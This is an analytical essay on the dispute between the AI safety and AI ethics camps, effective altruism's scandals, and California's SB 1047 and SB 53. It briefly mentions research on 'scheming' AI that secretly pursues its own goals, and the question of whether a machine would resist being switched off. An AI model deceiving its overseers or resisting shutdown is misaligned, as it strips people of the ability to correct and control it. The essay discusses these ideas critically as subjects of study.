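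The two sides mostly disagree about how likely extinction is. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. Richards and his co-authors compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. The comparison is a good answer to someone who argues from a one-in-a-billion chance of doom, but not to someone who thinks the chance is 5%, the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. If the chance really is 5%, attention to extinction is not a distraction, even if it displaces something else.

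### "Stochastic Parrots" and TESCREAL

The pause letter of March 2023 cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", whose title compares language models to parrots that repeat plausible strings of words without understanding them. Gebru wrote it with the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team, and Gebru lost her job there in a dispute over the paper, though Google said she had resigned. None of the four wanted to be cited in support of the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

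They published a joint reply on 31 March through Gebru's new organization, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that identify AI-generated media, but accused the signers of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of ignoring exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power (DAIR, 2023). In their view, these priorities came from the dangerous ideology of longtermism, which holds that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

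The four agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders should not make these decisions, but they did not want to leave them to academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money either. They wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, such as gig workers, artists, immigrants at automated borders and the workers who filter disturbing material out of AI systems' output.

Someone who filters the output of AI systems knows things about that output that Geoffrey Hinton does not. But this experience is with existing systems, so it provides little evidence about whether a much more capable one would escape control. Hinton's research could not settle that question either.

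Parts of the reply were unfair to the letter. The signers had warned about propaganda, which is close to one of the harms the reply accused them of ignoring. The argument for existential risk also doesn't require a sentient machine, so people can reject the idea that chatbots have feelings and still worry about what a capable system might do. The letter asked the leading companies to stop training their most powerful models, which would be an unusual request for industry hype to make. The reply's complaint about unequal attention was better founded, because famous signatures had brought the letter coverage that years of research on bias had not received.

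In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also coined an acronym, TESCREAL, for the beliefs they saw behind both the race to build human-level AI and the fear of it. On DAIR's *TESCREAL* page, it stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Extropians were an early group of transhumanists, singularitarians expect superhuman AI and want to help bring it about, and cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space.) In the paper behind DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive towards human-level AI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They say that enthusiasts and doomsayers both expect AI to bring either utopia or extinction.

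Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, calls these beliefs only loosely connected and questions whether the label is informative. The label does fit the early history, since many supporters of the Singularity Institute's transhumanist founders later became effective altruists. But it groups people who want to build superhuman AI quickly with people who would use airstrikes to prevent it. It also doesn't fit later converts such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell well, because they came from mainstream computer science.

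This history mainly helps a listener judge how independent the warnings are, so it is reasonable to ask where people learned the argument. But whether a machine would have reason to resist being switched off doesn't depend on what anyone's intellectual predecessors thought about heredity. Using the label to rule out the argument would be boundary work, in Gieryn's sense. So would dismissing the critics' evidence of bias because of their left-wing politics, as some people on the safety side have done.

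### Whether the warnings took attention from present harms

The claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms can be at least partly tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read five news items about catastrophic risks from AI, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the writing uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times.

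Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter. If extinction news distracts people from immediate harms, those who read it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences, and a negative one would support the critics.

| Experiment | Participants | AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | Likelihood of those harms (1–10) | Their impact (1–10) |
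|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it is evidence against the distraction claim. The −0.42 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted P value of 0.051. It would have supported the critics if the larger June experiment had repeated it, but the effect there was positive. Participants in June also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

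*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich press release, Emma Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. Her more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Each participant could rate both dangers 9 out of 10, but a parliament can't spend the same afternoon on two bills. Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of news coverage.

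A writer who works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the safety camp looked outside the laboratory for signs that existential risk was drawing attention away from AI ethics. Google searches for most of the prominent ethics researchers and organizations were at least as common after the spring of 2023 as before. Several critics, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than ever, perhaps because reporters who cover a warning want someone to dispute it. But interest in all kinds of AI topics was growing, which could have hidden a shift in attention away from ethics. After the writer adjusted for that growth, most of the effects of interest in existential risk were too small to distinguish from zero. More interest in existential risk went with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League. The writer called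 this weak evidence because other causes could have affected the searches.

The experiments and the search data don't cover funding or laws. The critics kept receiving grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million to DAIR and $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, and that November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. Nobody knows whether foundations would have given more without the extinction statement. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Ahmed found its language on those harms vaguer than she wanted, but we can't tell whether extinction fears made it vaguer.

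Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. AI ethics lost this safety funding only if the donors would otherwise have spent it on AI ethics. Most of them gave because they feared a catastrophe, so they might well have funded work on pandemics or malaria nets instead.

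A House of Lords committee took the critics' side, saying that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Campaigners worried about extinction may also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on the public and reported that talk of jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI, while warnings of extinction had not led to sustained activism.

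### How AI safety trains and chooses its experts

The critics also thought that AI safety had become a closed world with its own ways of deciding who was an expert. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton University began to study this in the spring of 2022. They read the field's founding texts, traced which research, fellowships and organizations its donors paid for, and described what that money had produced. The full study appeared in 2024 in *First Monday*, in the same special issue as the TESCREAL paper. Like Gieryn, the issue's editors saw a struggle over authority. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes their view that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer scientists can publish.

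The Princeton group found four practices that held the AI safety community together:

- **Online community-building.** A student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can find people to discuss it with on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours may then steer the student towards a job in AI alignment, at OpenAI for example.
- **Forecasting.** Organizations pay forecasters to predict when AI will reach a given score on a test. If a model gets there early, some people take this as a reason to spend more on safety.
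- **Research.** Much of it deals with unexpected abilities in larger models, with alignment, and with rare but very destructive failures. Bias and privacy come under a catch-all heading called "systemic safety".
- **Prizes.** Funders have offered up to $1 million in a single competition for code or papers on a safety problem. They increasingly attach these competitions to ordinary computer science conferences, which brings the subject to researchers who would never visit the forums.

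Ahmed acknowledged that a growing number of newcomers had no connection with effective altruism. But they still had to pass through institutions that effective altruists had shaped, and she feared an "epistemic monoculture", in which one way of thinking about AI's dangers crowds out the others.

Any young field needs training, money and places to talk, so the four practices alone do not show that AI safety has closed itself off. The method may also exaggerate how close-knit the field is, because researchers who start from the donors' grants will mostly find people those donors chose. Still, if the same few donors pay for the training, the forecasts and the prizes, listeners have good reason not to treat every safety researcher's opinion as independent.

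### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. They then drew a network linking coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

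In 83.1% of these co-authorship links, both authors were on the same side. The figures imply that about 47% of links joined two safety researchers, 36% joined two ethics researchers and 17% joined one of each. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about half the links would have been mixed. Chains of co-authors also connected the two groups less often than chance would predict. Within five steps, they linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

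Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% lie on 88%. Most of this dependence on a few people has little to do with the conflict between the fields. The figures were still 53% and 86% with the safety and ethics labels shuffled, because a few prolific authors connect almost any scientific network.

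The 83% figure also needs careful interpretation, because 51% of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both fields. The percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if every link joins people classed as either safety or ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one field. If they left them out, the figure describes only the more specialized half of the researchers.

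Co-authorship is a narrow measure of contact, since people can read and cite each other without writing a paper together. The sample also excludes forum posts and preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears. Still, the network strengthens Mitchell's objection to AI Impacts' surveys, because surveys that leave out the ethics conferences miss many of the people on one side of the divide.

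### Publishing on forums

AI ethics has its own peer-reviewed conferences, whereas much of AI safety developed on web forums. Many alignment researchers still publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, and some of their work is never published elsewhere.

AI safety researchers who post their work on forums instead of submitting it to peer review do so mainly for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. A researcher who expects human-level AI in two years would spend an eighth of the remaining time waiting for reviewers. On a forum, well-informed readers may answer in detail within days. Peer review also has faults, since famous names can sway reviewers and some overworked reviewers in machine learning now use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Most machine-learning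 researchers also post their papers online before review, so AI safety researchers are not unusual in wanting to publish quickly.

AI safety research is unusual in who checks it. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. That probably keeps out a lot of nonsense, but it also means an author's first critics tend to share the author's assumptions. The AI researcher David Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

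This speed hurt AI safety researchers' credibility with outsiders. Krueger said that some established academics who visited LessWrong concluded that its users were very confident and knew very little. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel when someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods. One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI, meaning AI that secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago. They thought investigators in both fields tended to see what they hoped or feared to see. The group wanted better evidence because it took the risk of scheming seriously.

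Transformer's criticism deserves extra weight because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field that the article criticizes. The publication therefore has little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

Work published outside journals loses the most credibility with audiences who cannot judge it themselves. A legislative aide will probably not read a 40-page forum post on deceptive models, but may well ask whether it appeared in a journal.

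### Proposals for explicit research norms

In 2026 several researchers proposed ways for AI safety to earn trust outside the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) starts from four norms of science that Robert Merton described. Scientists should share their findings, judge claims by method instead of authority, put aside personal interests and scrutinize claims collectively. Navaie thinks safety research needs stricter rules than ordinary AI research because it has to show that something will not happen. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time does well on most tests but might cause a catastrophe in the other 0.1%.

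He proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish their failures and release their data and code unless they could explain why doing so would be dangerous. They would commission at least one independent team to try to refute any major safety claim, and publish the team's criticism alongside the paper. Reviewers would score each principle as absent, partly met or met.

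In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten published alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations properly. With so small a sample, the true share of alignment papers with such checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also did all the coding himself and had no comparison group from ordinary AI research, where he says independent replication is uncommon too. The pilot suggests that independent checks are rare in alignment research, but not that AI safety is worse than neighbouring fields or that the forums are the cause.

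Roytburg and Miller propose bringing AI safety and AI ethics researchers together through joint conference tracks, with review panels drawn from both fields, and papers that technical researchers and social scientists must write together. They also want shared tests, so that neither field could declare a model safe alone. To pass, a model might have to resist users' attempts to bypass its safeguards and also treat different groups of people fairly. Whoever appointed the review panels would still have to decide which researchers were qualified to serve on them.

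A team that adopted Navaie's code alone would publish later than its rivals, because it would have to wait for someone else to attack its results. Navaie therefore treats adoption as a coordination problem, and he designed the scoring so that conferences, funders and laboratories could apply the same rules to everyone.

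## Effective altruism's scandals and the defeat of California's SB 1047, 2022–2024

Effective altruists ran or paid for most of the fellowships, forums and prizes that Ahmed's group traced, so a scandal in their movement could hurt AI safety even if no safety researcher had done anything wrong. Three scandals broke within about a year, beginning in November 2022. In February 2024, a California senator introduced a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models, and its opponents quickly pointed out which of its supporters were effective altruists.

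### A shared reputation

Effective altruists came to AI through their method of choosing causes, which compares problems by how many people each one affects, how much a donation could help, and how few others are working on it. A 1% chance of AI killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, even before counting future generations, and anyone who accepts that estimate will struggle to justify spending on much else. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight. The movement's interest in AI therefore depended heavily on a probability that nobody could measure.

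Holden Karnofsky, who had advised donors against the Singularity Institute in 2012, later came to think the number was high enough. His organization, Open Philanthropy, grew out of GiveWell and gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI risk a priority in 2016 and promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, the year Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls AI safety and effective altruism "deeply entangled", since many of the best-known safety researchers still speak at effective altruism conferences and share the movement's donors.

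For years, AI safety benefited from its ties to effective altruism, which provided money and talented recruits when few others would. But those ties also made the field's reputation depend on people it did not choose.

### FTX

By 2022 effective altruism's most celebrated new donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As a student he had met William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of the movement, and decided to earn as much as he could and give it away. His FTX Future Fund promised more than $100 million in 2022 to projects meant to protect the long-term future, including work on AI. He and his companies also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. That November, customers discovered that FTX could not return their deposits because Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm use them. FTX went bankrupt within days, and the fund's staff resigned.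 A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Bankman-Fried's fraud is some evidence about effective altruists' judgement, since several of their leaders had vouched for him, but it is no evidence about whether people can control advanced AI. Critics also saw it as a warning about reasoning from expected value. In an interview in March 2022, Bankman-Fried, who was funding work to prevent human extinction, had said that he would in principle accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and then keep betting. After ten rounds, the chance that anything was left would be about 1 in 840.

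The FTX scandal made funders more cautious about reputational risk, but it did not stop the Center for AI Safety's warning from being heard. FTX's charitable arm had given the center $6.5 million, and the bankruptcy lawyers later went to court for details of the money. Six months after the collapse, Hinton, Bengio and the AI company heads still signed the center's extinction statement.

### Advisers in Washington and directors in San Francisco

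Effective altruism's next embarrassment was over its political influence. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told him that the network drew lawmakers' attention to remote catastrophes and favoured licensing rules that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to the same donors. Horizon denied that its funders influenced its placements. In December Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI.

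That December, Politico also reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific society. A careful listener would discount both sets of advisers somewhat. But the reports probably hurt the safety side more, because people expect Google to lobby, while the usefulness of the safety side's fellows depended on lawmakers seeing them as neutral experts.

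On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was reinstated, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

The investor Vinod Khosla blamed Altman's firing on the directors' belief in effective altruism, and many commentators agreed. There is little evidence that fear of extinction drove the decision. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days before Altman returned, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Lawyers who reviewed the firing for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, including about the company's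 safety processes. But the directors had explained so little at the time that critics could attribute their decision to effective altruism, which made people who worried about AI look ready to wreck a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

### Who had heard of effective altruism?

Few Americans knew enough about effective altruism to think worse of it after its scandals. In 2022, before FTX collapsed, Rethink Priorities estimated that fewer than 3% of American adults had a reasonable idea of what it was. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could barely have detected the change even if all of them had since turned against the movement.

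The damage was much easier to see inside the movement. When Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists after the collapse, more than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Nobody seems to have polled legislative aides or investors in the same way, so the evidence about elites is mostly anecdotal. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley saw effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", a senator known for fighting big companies, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil". In other words, investors disliked them for favoring regulation, and progressives thought they were agents of the technology industry. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that everybody else mostly asks who effective altruists are.

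This contrast matters for a bill because a governor hears far more from investors, donors and members of Congress than from typical voters. A bad reputation among them can hurt the bill's chances with him even if it doesn't appear in polls.

### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He drafted it with help from Dan Hendrycks. The lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, along with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice.

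The bill applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, which was more than the estimated cost of any known model. It also covered new versions that somebody had fine-tuned, or trained further, at a cost of more than $10 million. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy, would have required developers to take several steps:

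- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft, write and publish a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down.
- Before release, they had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.
- Every year from 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor. They also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Wiener's team took much the same approach as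 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A legislator who thought extinction was absurd could still vote for the bill out of concern about bioweapons or attacks on the power grid.

### "EA just doing EA things"

Although the sponsors tried to set their beliefs aside, opponents kept bringing them up. In July, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) described the fight as, at first glance, one between "doomers" and "accelerationists" who wanted AI as fast as possible. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things". Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* claimed that almost everyone relevant outside the movement had opposed the bill for months. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of the year, described the campaign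 as a top-down movement funded by a few billionaires.

Some of this was accurate. Open Philanthropy did fund the Center for AI Safety, which was a reason to be careful about trusting the center's view of how large the risk was. But legislators could read the bill themselves to see what it required. The coalition behind it also included supporters outside effective altruism, such as a large service workers' union, the *Los Angeles Times* and Elon Musk, who said it was a tough call but endorsed the bill in late August. The California Senate passed an earlier version 32–1 in May, and the Assembly passed the bill 49–15 in August, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from the senator's office.

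### Two godfathers and a godmother

Each side in the argument over the bill put forward its most famous scientists. On 6 August Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image database ImageNet helped start the boom in neural networks, attacked the bill in Fortune, which put her nickname, "the Godmother of AI", in the headline. The next day two of the "godfathers", Hinton and Bengio, wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill with Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun sided with Li. Lovely (2024) reported in The Nation that LeCun asked whether the bill would mean the end of the state's technology industry.

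Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the US ecosystem*, argued that developers could not foresee every misuse of their models and would become defensive if held liable. She thought the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because nobody would build on a published model that might suddenly disappear. University researchers and students depend on published models too. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, an objection that many AI ethics researchers would have recognized.

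Li's account of the kill switch does not match the bill's final text. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so a student's downloaded copy would have kept working. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists this limit among the amendments Wiener made for the open-source community. The AI researcher Marcus told Li in an open letter that her description of the liability rules did not match his understanding of the bill either. Wiener said the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to do its safety evaluation or act on the risk.

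But Li's broader worry still applies despite these corrections. A company that published a model for anyone to download would still have had a duty of reasonable care over many of the modified copies, which it could not monitor or recall. A cautious legal department might well have advised against publishing, and Li's students would then have lost access to the model even without a kill switch.

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum". They pointed out that it required no licence and relied on companies to assess their own risks. When investors called the risks science fiction, they replied that companies with nothing to fear should not mind being accountable. This reply is inadequate, because tests and audits cost money even if the danger is imaginary. They also described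 themselves as some of the experts who understood the systems best, and asked readers to trust their judgment that the risks were probable enough to justify precautions. In a later Fortune article, Bengio (2024) called the bill technically sound.

Experts on both sides had interests that readers might have wanted to know about. Li had founded a start-up, World Labs, which the short biography above her article did not mention. Lovely wrote in *with newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy* that World Labs' backers included Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that led the public campaign against the bill. World Labs had raised $230 million, so it was unlikely to spend $100 million on training one model soon, and the bill would probably not have applied to it, but its investors had more at stake. On the other side, Hendrycks had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools,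 and he gave up his stake after critics said that the bill might bring it customers.

### An expert for either answer

Politicians and lobbyists used Li's article almost immediately. The state's main business lobby cited "a renowned computer scientist" alongside its own opposition (CalChamber, 2024). On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined them a day later, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and praising Li as California's top AI academic. Wiener's office replied that Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited AI researchers of all time.

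Pelosi may have had other motives. Fortune (2024) noted that Wiener wanted her seat in Congress and might have had to run against her daughter for it. Pelosi told KQED that her position had nothing to do with elections. Garrison Lovely, a journalist sympathetic to the bill, reported in The American Prospect that Pelosi's household owned at least $16 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. He also calculated that three of the eight members, who represented parts of Silicon Valley, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors and other software firms, and from those companies' employees. These donations do not prove that anyone changed a vote, and Silicon Valley's representatives would hear from its employers in any case.

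Two of the three, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote a more detailed letter whose arguments did not depend on any famous name. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that scientists had not yet developed reliable tests for the dangers the bill addressed, so the law would require companies to meet standards that did not exist. They wanted Congress to control the physical tools for making biological and chemical weapons instead, since a model published in another state would reach California through the internet anyway. They welcomed the bill's protection for whistleblowers. They also cited experts, including Emily Bender, the linguist who had helped to write "Stochastic Parrots", and said her testimony to Congress contradicted many of the bill's assumptions.

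A lawmaker can learn little from seeing famous names on both sides of a bill. Suppose there are 200 AI scientists a lawmaker would consider eminent. If 90% of them favour the bill, the other 20 are still more than enough for an op-ed, a public letter and a few interviews. If only 10% favour it, the 20 supporters can do the same. Either way, the lawmaker sees three or four famous names on each side and can't tell a near-consensus for the bill from a near-consensus against it. Counting citations doesn't help, because it identifies the most famous scientist rather than the balance of opinion.

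A survey of the field would be more useful. Wiener's office cited AI Impacts' finding that 70% of researchers wanted safety to have higher priority, but someone can want more safety research and still oppose this bill. Most of the dispute also lay outside the scientists' specialities. Lawyers and economists are the people to ask whether liability would discourage companies from publishing their models, and Lessig was the only lawyer among the seven celebrated academics here.

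Because experts were divided, a politician who already leaned towards signing or vetoing the bill could cite a respected expert who agreed.

### What voters thought

The two sides also fought over public opinion. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted Rosenblatt's poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), whose question described fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies" and gave no argument in favour of the bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had earlier found strong support for the bill in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. After complaints about the poll's wording, the institute wrote new questions with Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a critic of the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative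 Poll*.

| 2024 | Pollster | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | David Binder Research, for one of the bill's sponsors | 77% | – |
| July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| August | Bold Decision (Rosenblatt), promoted by the Chamber | 28% | 46% |
| September | AIPI, with wording agreed with Ball | 62% | 25% |

The September poll deserves the most weight, because an opponent had agreed to its wording. One of its questions also bears on status. When the pollsters named some of the bill's supporters, including Hinton, Bengio and Musk, and some of its critics, including Pelosi, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics, a lead of 15 points, down from 37.

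The polling shows no sign that the support of two Turing Award winners made the bill more popular than it already was, or that voters had turned against it because effective altruists were behind it. It also does not establish that Hinton's name reduced support for the bill, because the pollsters gave new arguments along with the names, asked respondents whom they agreed with instead of whether they supported the bill, and named no AI scientist among the critics.

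### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost (Newsom, 2024). A small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

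Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. In March 2023, people in the White House briefing room had laughed at a prediction of extinction. Eighteen months later, Newsom, whose state is home to most leading AI companies, accepted much of the premise of a bill about catastrophic risks from AI but vetoed it. In terms of the stages in the first section, supporters had gained a hearing and a fair amount of belief, but had failed to get action.

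In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was time to amend it. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), a statement from House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that any rules should rest on empirical data.

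### What decided the outcome

The supporters' reputation is the weakest explanation for the veto. Legislators had heard the same jokes about doomers and effective altruists as Newsom had, and they passed the bill by about three to one. Newsom called the bill well-intentioned and never mentioned who had sponsored it. He may have cited the supporters' reputation in private, but nobody has produced evidence that he did.

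Li's standing is a more plausible explanation for the veto. Pelosi cited her by name, and when Newsom announced the veto he turned to a group of experts that she would help lead, as Fortune (2024) reported. But her article had been out for three weeks when the Assembly passed the bill, so her authority, if it was decisive, swayed Newsom but not most of the Assembly. Newsom might have had the same doubts without her, and she was a convenient person to cite in support of them.

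The companies' opposition explains the difference between the legislature and the governor somewhat better. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead, a case the firm set out in a letter (a16z 2024). It also hired a lobbyist who was a friend of Newsom's, and Y Combinator hired one with close ties to him. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, doubted that the loudest of these opponents had the most political influence. A governor is also responsible for the whole state's economy and gets blamed if employers leave. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom said at a technology conference that he worried the bill might have a chilling effect, particularly on open source. He also vetoed roughly one in six of the bills he received that year, so a veto did not require an unusual reason.

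The industry was divided, however. Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 employees of leading AI companies backed it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The lobbying may have succeeded partly because it raised real problems, such as open models and the lack of settled tests. Looking at what Newsom signed a year later is the best way to separate these influences.

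### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Li led the governor's working group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. In their final report, in June 2025, they recommended that companies disclose their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents, and that outsiders be able to check companies' claims. They did not endorse predictions of extinction, but they gave the doomers' concerns an official place in state policy by arguing that policy should anticipate dangers nobody had yet observed. They reasoned that people did not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it could do great harm.

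After the veto, some supporters talked about forming a broader alliance with unions and AI ethics campaigners. Ball's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Hyperdimensional, warned of sweeping new regulation. Wiener instead wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, that followed much of the working group's advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
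|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |

Newsom had objected to SB 1047 mainly because it singled out models by size. He signed SB 53 even though it did the same, using the same threshold of computing operations. SB 53 left out the duties that companies had most disliked: the general duty of care, the audits and the shutdown requirement. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that last difference while lawmakers were still amending the bill. The leading companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so SB 53 mostly turned those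 promises into law, and Anthropic endorsed it. Two of SB 53's three sponsoring groups had also sponsored SB 1047, so its success is hard to explain if the sponsors' reputation had caused the first bill's defeat.

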